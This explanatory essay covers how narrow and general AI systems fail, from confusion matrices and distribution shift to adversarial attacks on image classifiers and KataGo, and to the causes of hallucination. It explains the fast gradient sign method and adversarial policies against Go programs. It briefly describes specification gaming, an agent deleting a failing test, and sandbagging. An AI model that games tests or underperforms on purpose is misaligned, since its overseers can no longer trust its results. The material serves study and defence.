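# How narrow and general AI systems fail, and how far their failures can be predicted and prevented

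## What narrow, general, capable and predictable mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program that does tasks which normally require human intelligence, such as recognising a face or drafting a letter. A narrow system does one kind of task, while a general system attempts almost any task that someone can describe to it in words. Both make mistakes. Engineers have spent decades learning to measure, forecast and reduce those of narrow systems, but people disagree about how much of that experience applies to general ones. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use words like "general", "failure" and "predictable" to mean several different things.

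### How these systems are made

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It shows the model an example, computes the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the right one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with the next example, often billions of times.

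For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. For example, an image classifier assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.11, and if the probability is only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Developers first train a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, with the same loss, using the next fragment of a text as the right answer. A model with a low loss predicts text well, but what it writes may still be false or unhelpful.

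The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this stage pre-training and describes a later stage, post-training, that refines the model for use. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called the reward. It can be based on which of two answers people prefer, or on an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

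Developers test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A benchmark score reliably predicts how well a system will perform in use only when the tasks it is used for resemble those in the benchmark. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a system and the data it receives later, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs starts receiving pictures taken at dusk. Sometimes an opponent creates this difference on purpose by altering an input so that the system gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

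An agent is a system that takes a series of actions with tools, each depending on the results of earlier ones. The model proposes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the loop continues until the task is done or someone stops it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that one model can have very different powers depending on the tools and environment that developers give it. Researchers in reinforcement learning use "agent" more widely, for anything that learns by acting and receiving reward, such as a program learning to play Go.

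### What general systems do in late 2026

The general systems of late 2026 do much more than chat. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does, according to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed it for projects such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo, where the system must first decide which figures to take from the source files. In Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*, Google's chief AI architect said that staff had seen Gemini 4 Carbon run for days while it traced and patched bugs in large codebases.

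These are mostly companies' descriptions of their own products, and a system that can run for days may not dependably finish its task. Still, Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, listed multi-day projects without human help among the things that most experts agreed general systems could not do. Such lists go out of date quickly, and capabilities relevant to AI research are both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post published on 20 November by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do.

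### Breadth of tasks and capability

AI systems range from narrow to general, and this is separate from how well they do their tasks. "Levels of AGI", which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, is the best-known scheme for separating the two. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for a system that matches people across most mental work.) It grades performance against skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as virtuoso and narrow. The early chatbots counted as general but only "emerging", about level with an unskilled person.

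The DeepMind scheme classes systems as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that breadth comes in degrees and proposed a scale from 0 to 5. A system at grade 1 masters one task and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks. Grade 2 covers a family of related tasks, grade 3 several families that require different mental abilities, grade 4 most human cognitive domains, and grade 5 all of them. They put AlphaGo at grade 1, a Waymo driverless car at 2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and a tool-using version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3. They did not grade an image classifier, but it fits their description of grade 1.

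| System | Breadth of tasks | Capability | Situations it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | One task: choose a label | High on pictures like those in its training | Any picture that someone feeds it |
| Go engine | One game | Above nearly all human players | A board with fixed rules |
| Driverless car | One family of tasks: driving | High within the conditions its makers approve | Public roads |
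| Language model that answers questions | Many families | Uneven: expert on some questions, poor on some easy ones | Whatever people ask |
| Agent that writes and runs code | Many families | Uneven, and very high on some engineering work | Live computer systems |

A program can do most of what a computer can do, from analysing a trial to sending an email, so the coding agent is about as broad as the model inside it, though it may look narrower than the question-answering model. Newer agents may also deserve a higher grade than 3, but people disagree about how much higher, and about what counts as AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and says that GPT-6 Astra likely marks its onset. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, so a system with large gaps in its abilities could meet OpenAI's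 definition and fail this one.

It can be hard to say how narrow or general a system is. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) gives an older rule of thumb, that a narrow system typically needs humans to reprogram it when its context changes even a little. A system with a narrow job can still have broad knowledge. Drexler's example in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is machine translation, a bounded task performed by systems that learn from open-ended text about everything. Similarly, OpenAI now offers a version of Astra for lawyers. Its use is narrow, but it is built on a general system, so there is little reason to expect its errors to resemble a classifier's.

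### The driverless car

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes a driverless car as a narrow system because it has one purpose, and leaves it out of scope. That classification fits the car's purpose, but on the road the car meets situations that nobody listed in advance, such as a mattress in the fast lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Bengio and colleagues call environments like this open-ended domains, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible case.

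Breadth of purpose (how many kinds of task a system takes on) and breadth of environment (how varied the situations are in which it does them) therefore need separate measurements. The Go engine is narrow on both, while the driverless car has a narrow purpose but a very wide environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo below ChatGPT-3.5 on generality but well above it on autonomy, 4 against 2. Waymo leads by the same margin on what they call efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A chatbot's bad advice does nothing until a person acts on it, whereas a car's bad turn takes effect at once, and no one can reset the street afterwards as they could a Go board.

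Separating breadth of purpose from breadth of environment helps to identify, roughly, what causes a failure. If the coding agent and the driverless car are both prone to a kind of error that the Go engine is not, the open environment is a likelier cause than breadth of purpose. Claims about "the problems of general AI" are often made without this comparison.

### Failures of competence and failures of aim

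A failure is behaviour that departs from what a system's makers or users intended, whether or not they wrote the intention down. The definition refers to intentions because a system can follow its instructions exactly and still do harm. Makers and users may intend different things. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to pick a lock frustrates its user but does what its maker wanted, so whether it failed depends on whose intention is the standard.

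In a failure of competence, the system could not do the task. For example, a classifier that learned from very few pictures of snow leopards labels one "leopard", and its user could not have got the right answer from it. In a failure of aim, the system could have done the task but did something else. *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) describes an imaginary self-driving car that is asked to get to the airport as fast as possible but has been given no reason to obey speed limits or avoid pedestrians. Such a car may drive with great skill. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on the stated objective in a way that its designers did not want. "Aim" here means the result that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, and does not imply wishes or feelings.

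To tell a lack of skill from a failure of aim, testers can keep the model the same and change the conditions. Suppose an agent is asked to make a program pass its tests and deletes the test that fails. The testers can lock the test files and ask again. If the agent now repairs the program, it had the skill all along, and the deletion was a failure of aim. If it still doesn't repair the program, the result is harder to interpret. The skill may be missing, the testers may not have found the instruction that brings it out, or the system may be performing below its ability on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

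Some errors are failures of both competence and aim. A language model that invents a legal citation lacks the real one, which is a failure of competence. If the model could have replied "I don't know" but invented the citation anyway, that is also a failure of aim. The distinction matters for forecasts because extra capability removes failures of competence, more or less by definition, but does not by itself correct failures of aim. With better driving skills, Krakovna's car would reach the airport sooner and might frighten more people on the way.

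### Five things one might predict

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats predictability as the extent to which someone can anticipate measurable results such as performance or safety. This definition doesn't specify which results to predict, or for which cases. There are at least five different targets of prediction, and a system can be easy to predict on one and nearly impossible to predict on another.

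The most familiar thing to predict is average error over many cases. Suppose a classifier mislabels 400 of 10,000 test photographs, or 4%. If the next 10,000 photographs come from the same source, the error rate will be between about 3.5% and 4.5% nineteen times in twenty, by ordinary sampling arithmetic. Error rates for agents are harder to predict, partly because each test costs more. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of assignments with several steps, has 122 tasks, according to IBTimes UK. If an agent completed 60% of them, its score would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way from chance alone. A customer's own assignments are also unlikely to come from the same source as the benchmark's.

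A forecaster may instead ask whether a future model will have a given ability. For example, will a classifier trained on ten times as many pictures tell two species of gull apart, or will next year's agent carry out a month-long software project? Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so before every expensive training run, developers try to predict the new model's accuracy from the amount of computation and text and the number of weights. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that are hard to foresee even with full information about the training.

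A user usually cares about success on one particular case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary driving systems, all of which succeed on 62.5% of journeys. System A fails when the road winds, and its probability of success follows a simple curve, 1/(1 + e^−(a + b*w*)), where *w* is how winding the road is and a and b are numbers fitted to past journeys. System B's failures depend on fog in the same way, and both variables are needed to predict the failures of C and D. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern, if they follow any. Passengers would be much safer with A than with F, because they could check the map and avoid travelling on winding roads. For a classifier, blur or poor light might predict failure in the same way.

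For agents, companies seldom publish results for individual questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts. It could have answered the other 37.5% wrong every time or only once in five, so its average accuracy over all attempts could be anything from 62.5% to 92.5%. Someone with a single question wants to know whether it is one the system answers correctly every time. The system's stated confidence can help if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

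Predicting the exact action is a much stricter requirement. An image classifier picks one label from a list. If its weights are fixed, it normally gives the same picture the same label each time, so anyone with a copy can find out beforehand what it will do. An agent may issue hundreds of commands, each depending on the result of the last. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same task soon diverge. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that anticipating every step is impractical and may not be desirable, because people want these systems to produce things people could not produce themselves.

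The outcome of a system's actions can be easier to predict than the actions themselves, because many routes can lead to the same result. A passenger may be confident of arriving without knowing which lane changes the car will make, and a programmer may expect working software without being able to guess the code. A classifier's outcome depends mostly on what happens outside the program. For example, the effect of a mislabelled scan depends on whether a doctor checks it. An agent's outcome includes everything that changed along the way, such as a deleted file or a message sent to the wrong customer, and a test that checks only whether the software works will miss those changes. Over longer periods, a forecast must also account for the people around the system. The number of hours a coding assistant will save a firm in six months depends on which tasks the staff learn to hand over to it, so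 testing the assistant alone is not enough to predict it.

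## How image classifiers and other narrow systems fail

The only mistake an image classifier can make is to pick the wrong label from its list. Engineers record these mistakes in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the classifier can output. The matrix below gives invented results for a classifier with three animal labels, tested on 100 pictures of each animal.

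| True animal | Output "cat" | Output "dog" | Output "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| Dog | 4 | 94 | 2 |
| Fox | 6 | 18 | 76 |

The diagonal cells count the correct answers, 262 out of 300, for an accuracy of 87%. Each of the other cells counts one kind of error. The classifier labels 18 foxes as dogs but only 2 dogs as foxes. The columns show how often each label is correct. Of the 81 pictures labelled "fox", 76 show a fox (94%), while only 94 of the 117 labelled "dog" show a dog (80%). This classifier often misses foxes but is usually right when it labels a picture "fox", at least where foxes are as common as cats and dogs.

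With *K* labels there are *K* × (*K* − 1) possible kinds of error, which makes 6 here. ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 999,000. They can all be listed before training begins, but most never occur. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reports that classifiers make only about eight errors per category on clean ImageNet pictures, so at least 99% of the possible kinds are absent. Researchers can also guess roughly which kinds will occur. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) compared networks' mistakes with the similarities between categories that the networks encode, and found that the two agreed better in networks that encode a deeper hierarchy of categories.

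The list is complete only for pictures that belong under one of the labels. If the three-label classifier receives a picture of a wolf or an empty field, it still outputs "cat", "dog" or "fox". The matrix also counts errors without giving their causes. The 18 foxes labelled as dogs might have been out of focus, standing on a lawn or partly hidden by a fence. Nobody can list all such causes beforehand, because the list would have to include everything that can affect a picture.

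### Distribution shift

An error rate measured in testing holds only for pictures from a similar source. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how similar the source has to be by repeating the procedure used to build ImageNet's test set. They took new photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels under the same instructions. With 10,000 new pictures, chance alone should have moved a model's accuracy by about one percentage point. Instead, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, equal to about five years of progress in the field. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%.

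Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates from the pool they had collected, the models' scores returned almost exactly to their original levels. If the original scores had been high partly because researchers had tuned model after model to fit the pictures in the old test set, the newest models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have dropped furthest. Instead, they dropped slightly less than the older ones.

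The ranking of the models hardly changed, and their accuracies followed a straight line: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points. For ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old set, the line gives 66.7%, and its measured accuracy was 67.0%. Someone who had scored a few models on both sets could therefore have predicted the other models' new scores quite well. However, the old scores alone did not show that accuracy would drop.

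In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tested image classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, they added up a network's error rates over the five levels and divided the sum by AlexNet's. ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures (23.9% against 43.5%), but 77% as many on corrupted ones. The figure was 57% for changes in brightness and 89% for blur like that of frosted glass. The extra errors that corruption added to a network's clean error rate had hardly decreased over several years of better networks.

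### Shortcuts

Shifts like these do damage partly because a classifier may have learned the wrong rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In its simplest example, a small network learned to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to tell them apart by location alone, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

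The training pictures could not have ruled this out. A rule based on shape, a rule based on position and a rule that counts white pixels (the moons were smaller) all give the right answers, with equally low loss. People find it obvious that shape is what matters, but the data do not contain that expectation. The same thing happens with photographs. If nearly all the cows in a collection stand on grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass, and will then fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

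A program trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays performed well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the hospital's scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others. Suppose half the scans come from a hospital where 60% of patients have pneumonia, and half from one where 10% do. A program that labels every scan from the first hospital "pneumonia" and every scan from the second "healthy" will be right 75% of the time without using any information about the lungs.

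Testing the program on thousands more scans from the same two hospitals would not expose the problem, but a few hundred from a third probably would. Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more data does not remove shortcuts on its own, since large collections have systematic biases too. Medical models still have this problem. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, differences in image resolution and hospital-specific workflows among the things models can learn instead of signs of disease.

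### Adversarial examples

The basic method of making an adversarial example takes one line of mathematics. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method. In the notation of a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), it is:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original picture, written as a list of pixel values, and *x*′ is the altered one. *L* is the loss, which is high when the model gives the right label, *y*, a low probability. The model's weights, θ, stay fixed. The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓ*L*, lists how fast the loss would rise with an increase in each pixel value. The sign function reduces each number in the gradient to its sign, +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) sets the size of the step. For example, if ε is 0.007, a pixel value of 0.500 becomes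 0.507 when brightening the pixel would raise the loss and 0.493 when darkening it would. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but it adjusts the weights to lower the loss while the pictures stay fixed.

Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon" by shifting each pixel value by ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The two pictures look identical to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the error to many tiny changes adding up. Suppose a model computes a score for "panda" by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. With *n* values and weights of average size *m*, the attack can shift the score by ε × *m* × *n*. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if *m* is 0.01, the shift is about 10.5. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, that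 is enough to lower the probability of "panda" from 99% to below 1%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by only about 0.03. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave similarly enough for the attack to work.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" altered pictures of handwritten digits more than it altered photographs, but the digits were still readable. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so its confidence gave no useful warning. The same altered picture often fools several models with different designs, so an attacker may not need access to the model under attack.

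Predicting how a classifier will handle adversarial examples is a different problem from predicting how it will handle corrupted pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as average accuracy over the corruptions that are likely to occur, which testers can estimate from a sample. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst change within some limit. Random changes almost never include the worst one, so a classifier can pass a very large number of random tests and still fail as soon as someone attacks it.

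### KataGo, a superhuman system with a blind spot

KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, is a useful test of whether such errors disappear once a system becomes good enough. Like a classifier, it chooses from a fixed list (the 361 points of the board, or a pass), and its opponent can only place stones or pass. It combines a neural network, which rates moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines for each move.

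In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attackers could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but had no access to its weights. The first one won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by creating positions in which KataGo passed too early and ended the game while behind on points. When the researchers added a rule that blocked such passes, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

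Researchers trained a second attacker against the patched version of KataGo, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It exploits a different weakness by steering the game until KataGo's stones form a large ring, then capturing the whole ring. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where one move takes over an hour on good home hardware.

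The attacker plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

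KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

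| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
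| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

After KataGo trained on ring positions, the original attacker no longer won any games, but with further training the attacker won 92% of them. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably work against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

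The defences still forced attackers to use more computation to succeed, and the new attacker in the table was almost harmless once KataGo searched more deeply. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself may never explore certain kinds of position. Even so, KataGo shows that a system can be very skilled on average and still make errors that an amateur would avoid. Such failures can occur even outside open environments like public roads, because an opponent can find unusual situations on a Go board.

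### What larger models and more data have changed

Image classifiers have improved so much since 2019 that ImageNet-C has lost much of its value as a test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models now learn from huge collections of web pictures, many of which are already blurred, noisy or badly compressed. A high score may only mean that the corruptions are familiar. They therefore designed six artificial distortions that rarely appear online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

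One large model sorted 99.8% of clean pictures correctly into 16 broad classes, but only 24.6% of those with stickers. After training on the distortions it reached 67.4%, so the pictures still contained enough information to classify most of them. Other models did much better, and the best of the 58 far outperformed the best of 19 human participants on three of the distortions, including the stickers. On the other three, the best model and the best human were about level. People had been well ahead on similar tests a few years earlier.

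Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* to separate the effects of model size and training data. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly labelled pictures that a model gets wrong after someone alters them. Averaged over six types of alteration, the rate was close to 50% for ResNet50, with 26 million weights, and 10.3% for the best model, with 1.1 billion. The rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weights and by about 3 for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models are usually trained on more data, so the researchers also estimated the two effects jointly and got 12.5 points for size and 0.5 for data. On that trend, reducing the rate from 30% to 5% would take a model a hundred times larger. Careful selection of data seemed to matter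 more than quantity. The best model had learned from 142 million selected pictures, and models trained on about 155 times as many came close to its result but did not match it.

None of these attacks used the gradient, so the trend may not hold for the fast gradient sign method and its successors. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work on small pictures in which accuracy under gradient attacks rose with model size and data but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also fooled people. Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ResNet50 on pictures with coloured geometric shapes laid over them. The trained model handled new arrangements of the shapes but not new colours, much as KataGo's defences failed against new versions of the ring.

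In Zimmerli and colleagues' own comparison, people did better than every model. When the shapes were at their most opaque, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the conditions were different. Zimmerli and colleagues gave six people unlimited time and compared them with five fairly small models, whereas the participants in the *LAION-C* experiment saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and were compared with the best of 58 models. On many kinds of damaged picture, it is probably true that the best current models match people who have to answer quickly and that smaller models, which are cheaper to run, often don't.

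### Whether the mistakes resemble human ones

A model can be as accurate as a person and still make different mistakes. Researchers compare two observers' mistakes using error consistency, κ = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is how often both are right or both are wrong, and *e* is how often that would happen by chance. If a person and a model are each right on 90% of pictures, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). κ would be 0.4 if they agreed on 89.2%, and 1 if they failed on exactly the same pictures.

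Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for current models and people, the same range as for models from several years earlier. The models had become much more accurate, but their mistakes had not become more like people's. Low agreement doesn't always mean that a model sees strangely, since *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people shared far fewer wrong answers even with one another when the distortion was severe. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* found that models' errors are concentrated in fewer cells of the confusion matrix than people's and run more often in one direction, like the foxes labelled as dogs in the example above. That should make it easier to predict which labels a model will confuse, although it is still hard for a person to guess which pictures it will mislabel.

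A person checking a classifier's work catches more of its errors when the two make different mistakes. If each is wrong on 10% of pictures and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1%. If κ is 0.4, both are wrong on 4.6%. If their errors are identical, both are wrong on 10%, and the check catches nothing. These figures assume that the person looks at the picture before seeing the label, since people who see the label first may simply agree with it.

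### Where the harm comes from

Suppose a classifier is run on 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia. It misses 10 of those and raises 90 false alarms, so its accuracy is 90%. At one hospital, a radiologist reads every scan and uses the labels only to decide which to read first, so the 10 patients wait a little longer. At another, nobody reads the scans labeled healthy, and the same 10 patients go home untreated. The total harm is the number of errors of each type multiplied by the harm from one such error, added up over all types. How much harm each of the classifier's errors does depends mostly on the hospital's procedures.

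A less accurate setting can therefore do less harm. Most classifiers output a probability, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which a scan counts as pneumonia. Suppose a missed case does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The original threshold gives 10 missed cases and 90 false alarms, so the total harm, measured in false alarms, is 10 × 100 + 90 = 1,090. If a lower threshold gives 4 missed cases and 200 false alarms, accuracy falls to about 80%, but the total harm falls to 600.

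Where a system is used also determines how often an error repeats and whether anyone has a reason to cause it. Zimmerli and colleagues give the example of filters that screen uploaded pictures for harmful content. An altered picture that gets past such a filter once will normally keep getting past it until someone changes the filter. A hospital's X-ray program has the same technical weakness, but far fewer people would gain from attacking it.

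Wang and colleagues call the failures of Go programs entertaining but warn that similar failures in automated trading or driverless cars could have dire consequences. Trading and driving programs act too quickly for a person to check each output, so the safeguards have to be automatic. Some image classifiers give no label when a picture is doubtful, and some come with a mathematical guarantee that a small enough change to the picture won't change the label. Other safeguards are separate from the AI program. A car can carry a second type of sensor that detects obstacles regardless of how the camera's software labels them, and a trading firm can set a loss limit that automatically stops its program.

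## How general systems give wrong answers

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) listed AI failures from 1959 to 2016 in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. They described artificial general intelligence as a superset of all narrow AI systems and concluded that it would fail in all the ways those systems do, showing "a superset of failures". They also expected it to combine these failures in more complicated ways and to add new ones, some of which might threaten humanity's existence.

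General systems may inherit the errors of narrow systems, and they may also add new ones. A system inherits an error when it shares the cause, such as the same program or the same gap in the training data, and not simply because it is general. If a coding agent downloads KataGo and uses it to choose moves in a game of Go, the agent inherits KataGo's weakness against rings. There is no particular reason to expect that weakness in a language model that chooses its own moves, though it will probably play much worse.

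### Which of the classifier's errors remain

A multimodal model, which is a language model that also accepts pictures, avoids some of an image classifier's errors. The three-label classifier had to call a wolf a cat, a dog or a fox, but a multimodal model can answer "wolf". It can also say when a picture shows only an empty field.

Errors on damaged or altered pictures have become rarer with larger models and more training data, but they persist. Even GPT-4o and Gemini, two general systems of the time, had difficulty with the artificial distortions that Li and colleagues used. Most of the models that Li's and Zimmerli's teams tested process only pictures, so the results are better evidence about the effect of size and data than about generality.

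The causes of error seem to carry over from narrow systems to general ones more reliably than the errors themselves. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of a language model's mistakes to causes that also produce errors in classifiers, including distribution shift, false statements in the training data and models that fit the task poorly. One of its examples of distribution shift is the question of whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. Some models may get this question wrong because few training texts contain it.

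### Fabrication

Fabrication, also called hallucination, is a fluent, confident statement that is false or has no source. A classifier cannot fabricate in this sense because it can only choose from a list of answers its makers wrote, so it might label a fox "dog" but cannot invent an animal. A language model composes its answer piece by piece, so it can cite a book or a court case that does not exist. The wrong answers it might give are unlimited, so no confusion matrix could list them all.

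Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. They also asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

They trace such errors to a classification problem. Imagine a program that must sort responses into valid ones and errors. Half of its test cases are valid responses from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this job. If a question has *E* possible wrong responses, the program labels a response "valid" when the model's probability of producing it is above 1/*E*, and "error" otherwise. The model's own error rate then has a lower limit:

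error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − *V*/*E* − δ

*V* is the number of valid responses to the question. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training text above the 1/*E* threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

The limit follows from the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make. If it labels a tenth of the errors "valid", each of those has a probability above 1/*E*, so the model must produce one of them at least a tenth of the time. If it labels a tenth of the valid responses "error", a tenth of the training text lies below the threshold, and when δ is small, so does about a tenth of the model's output. Valid responses below the threshold can make up at most *V*/*E* of the model's total output, so the rest of that tenth must be errors. The limit includes a factor of 2 because each half of the test contributes only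 half of the classifier's error rate.

For a question about someone's birthday, *V* is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and *E* is 364. If the classification error is 10% and δ is 1%, the model must give a false date at least 18% of the time.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not read. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such facts are from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, which suggests how many more do not appear at all. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has just finished pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

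A program can still avoid fabrication entirely by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database and answering "I don't know" to everything else. The limit applies only to models with a small δ, but pre-training tends to produce such models, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

### Why models guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model can reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it says "I don't know" to the other 30. If it guesses, it scores about 73 and makes about 27 false statements.

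Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. The model that answers "I don't know" when unsure still scores 70, while the one that guesses drops to about −170.

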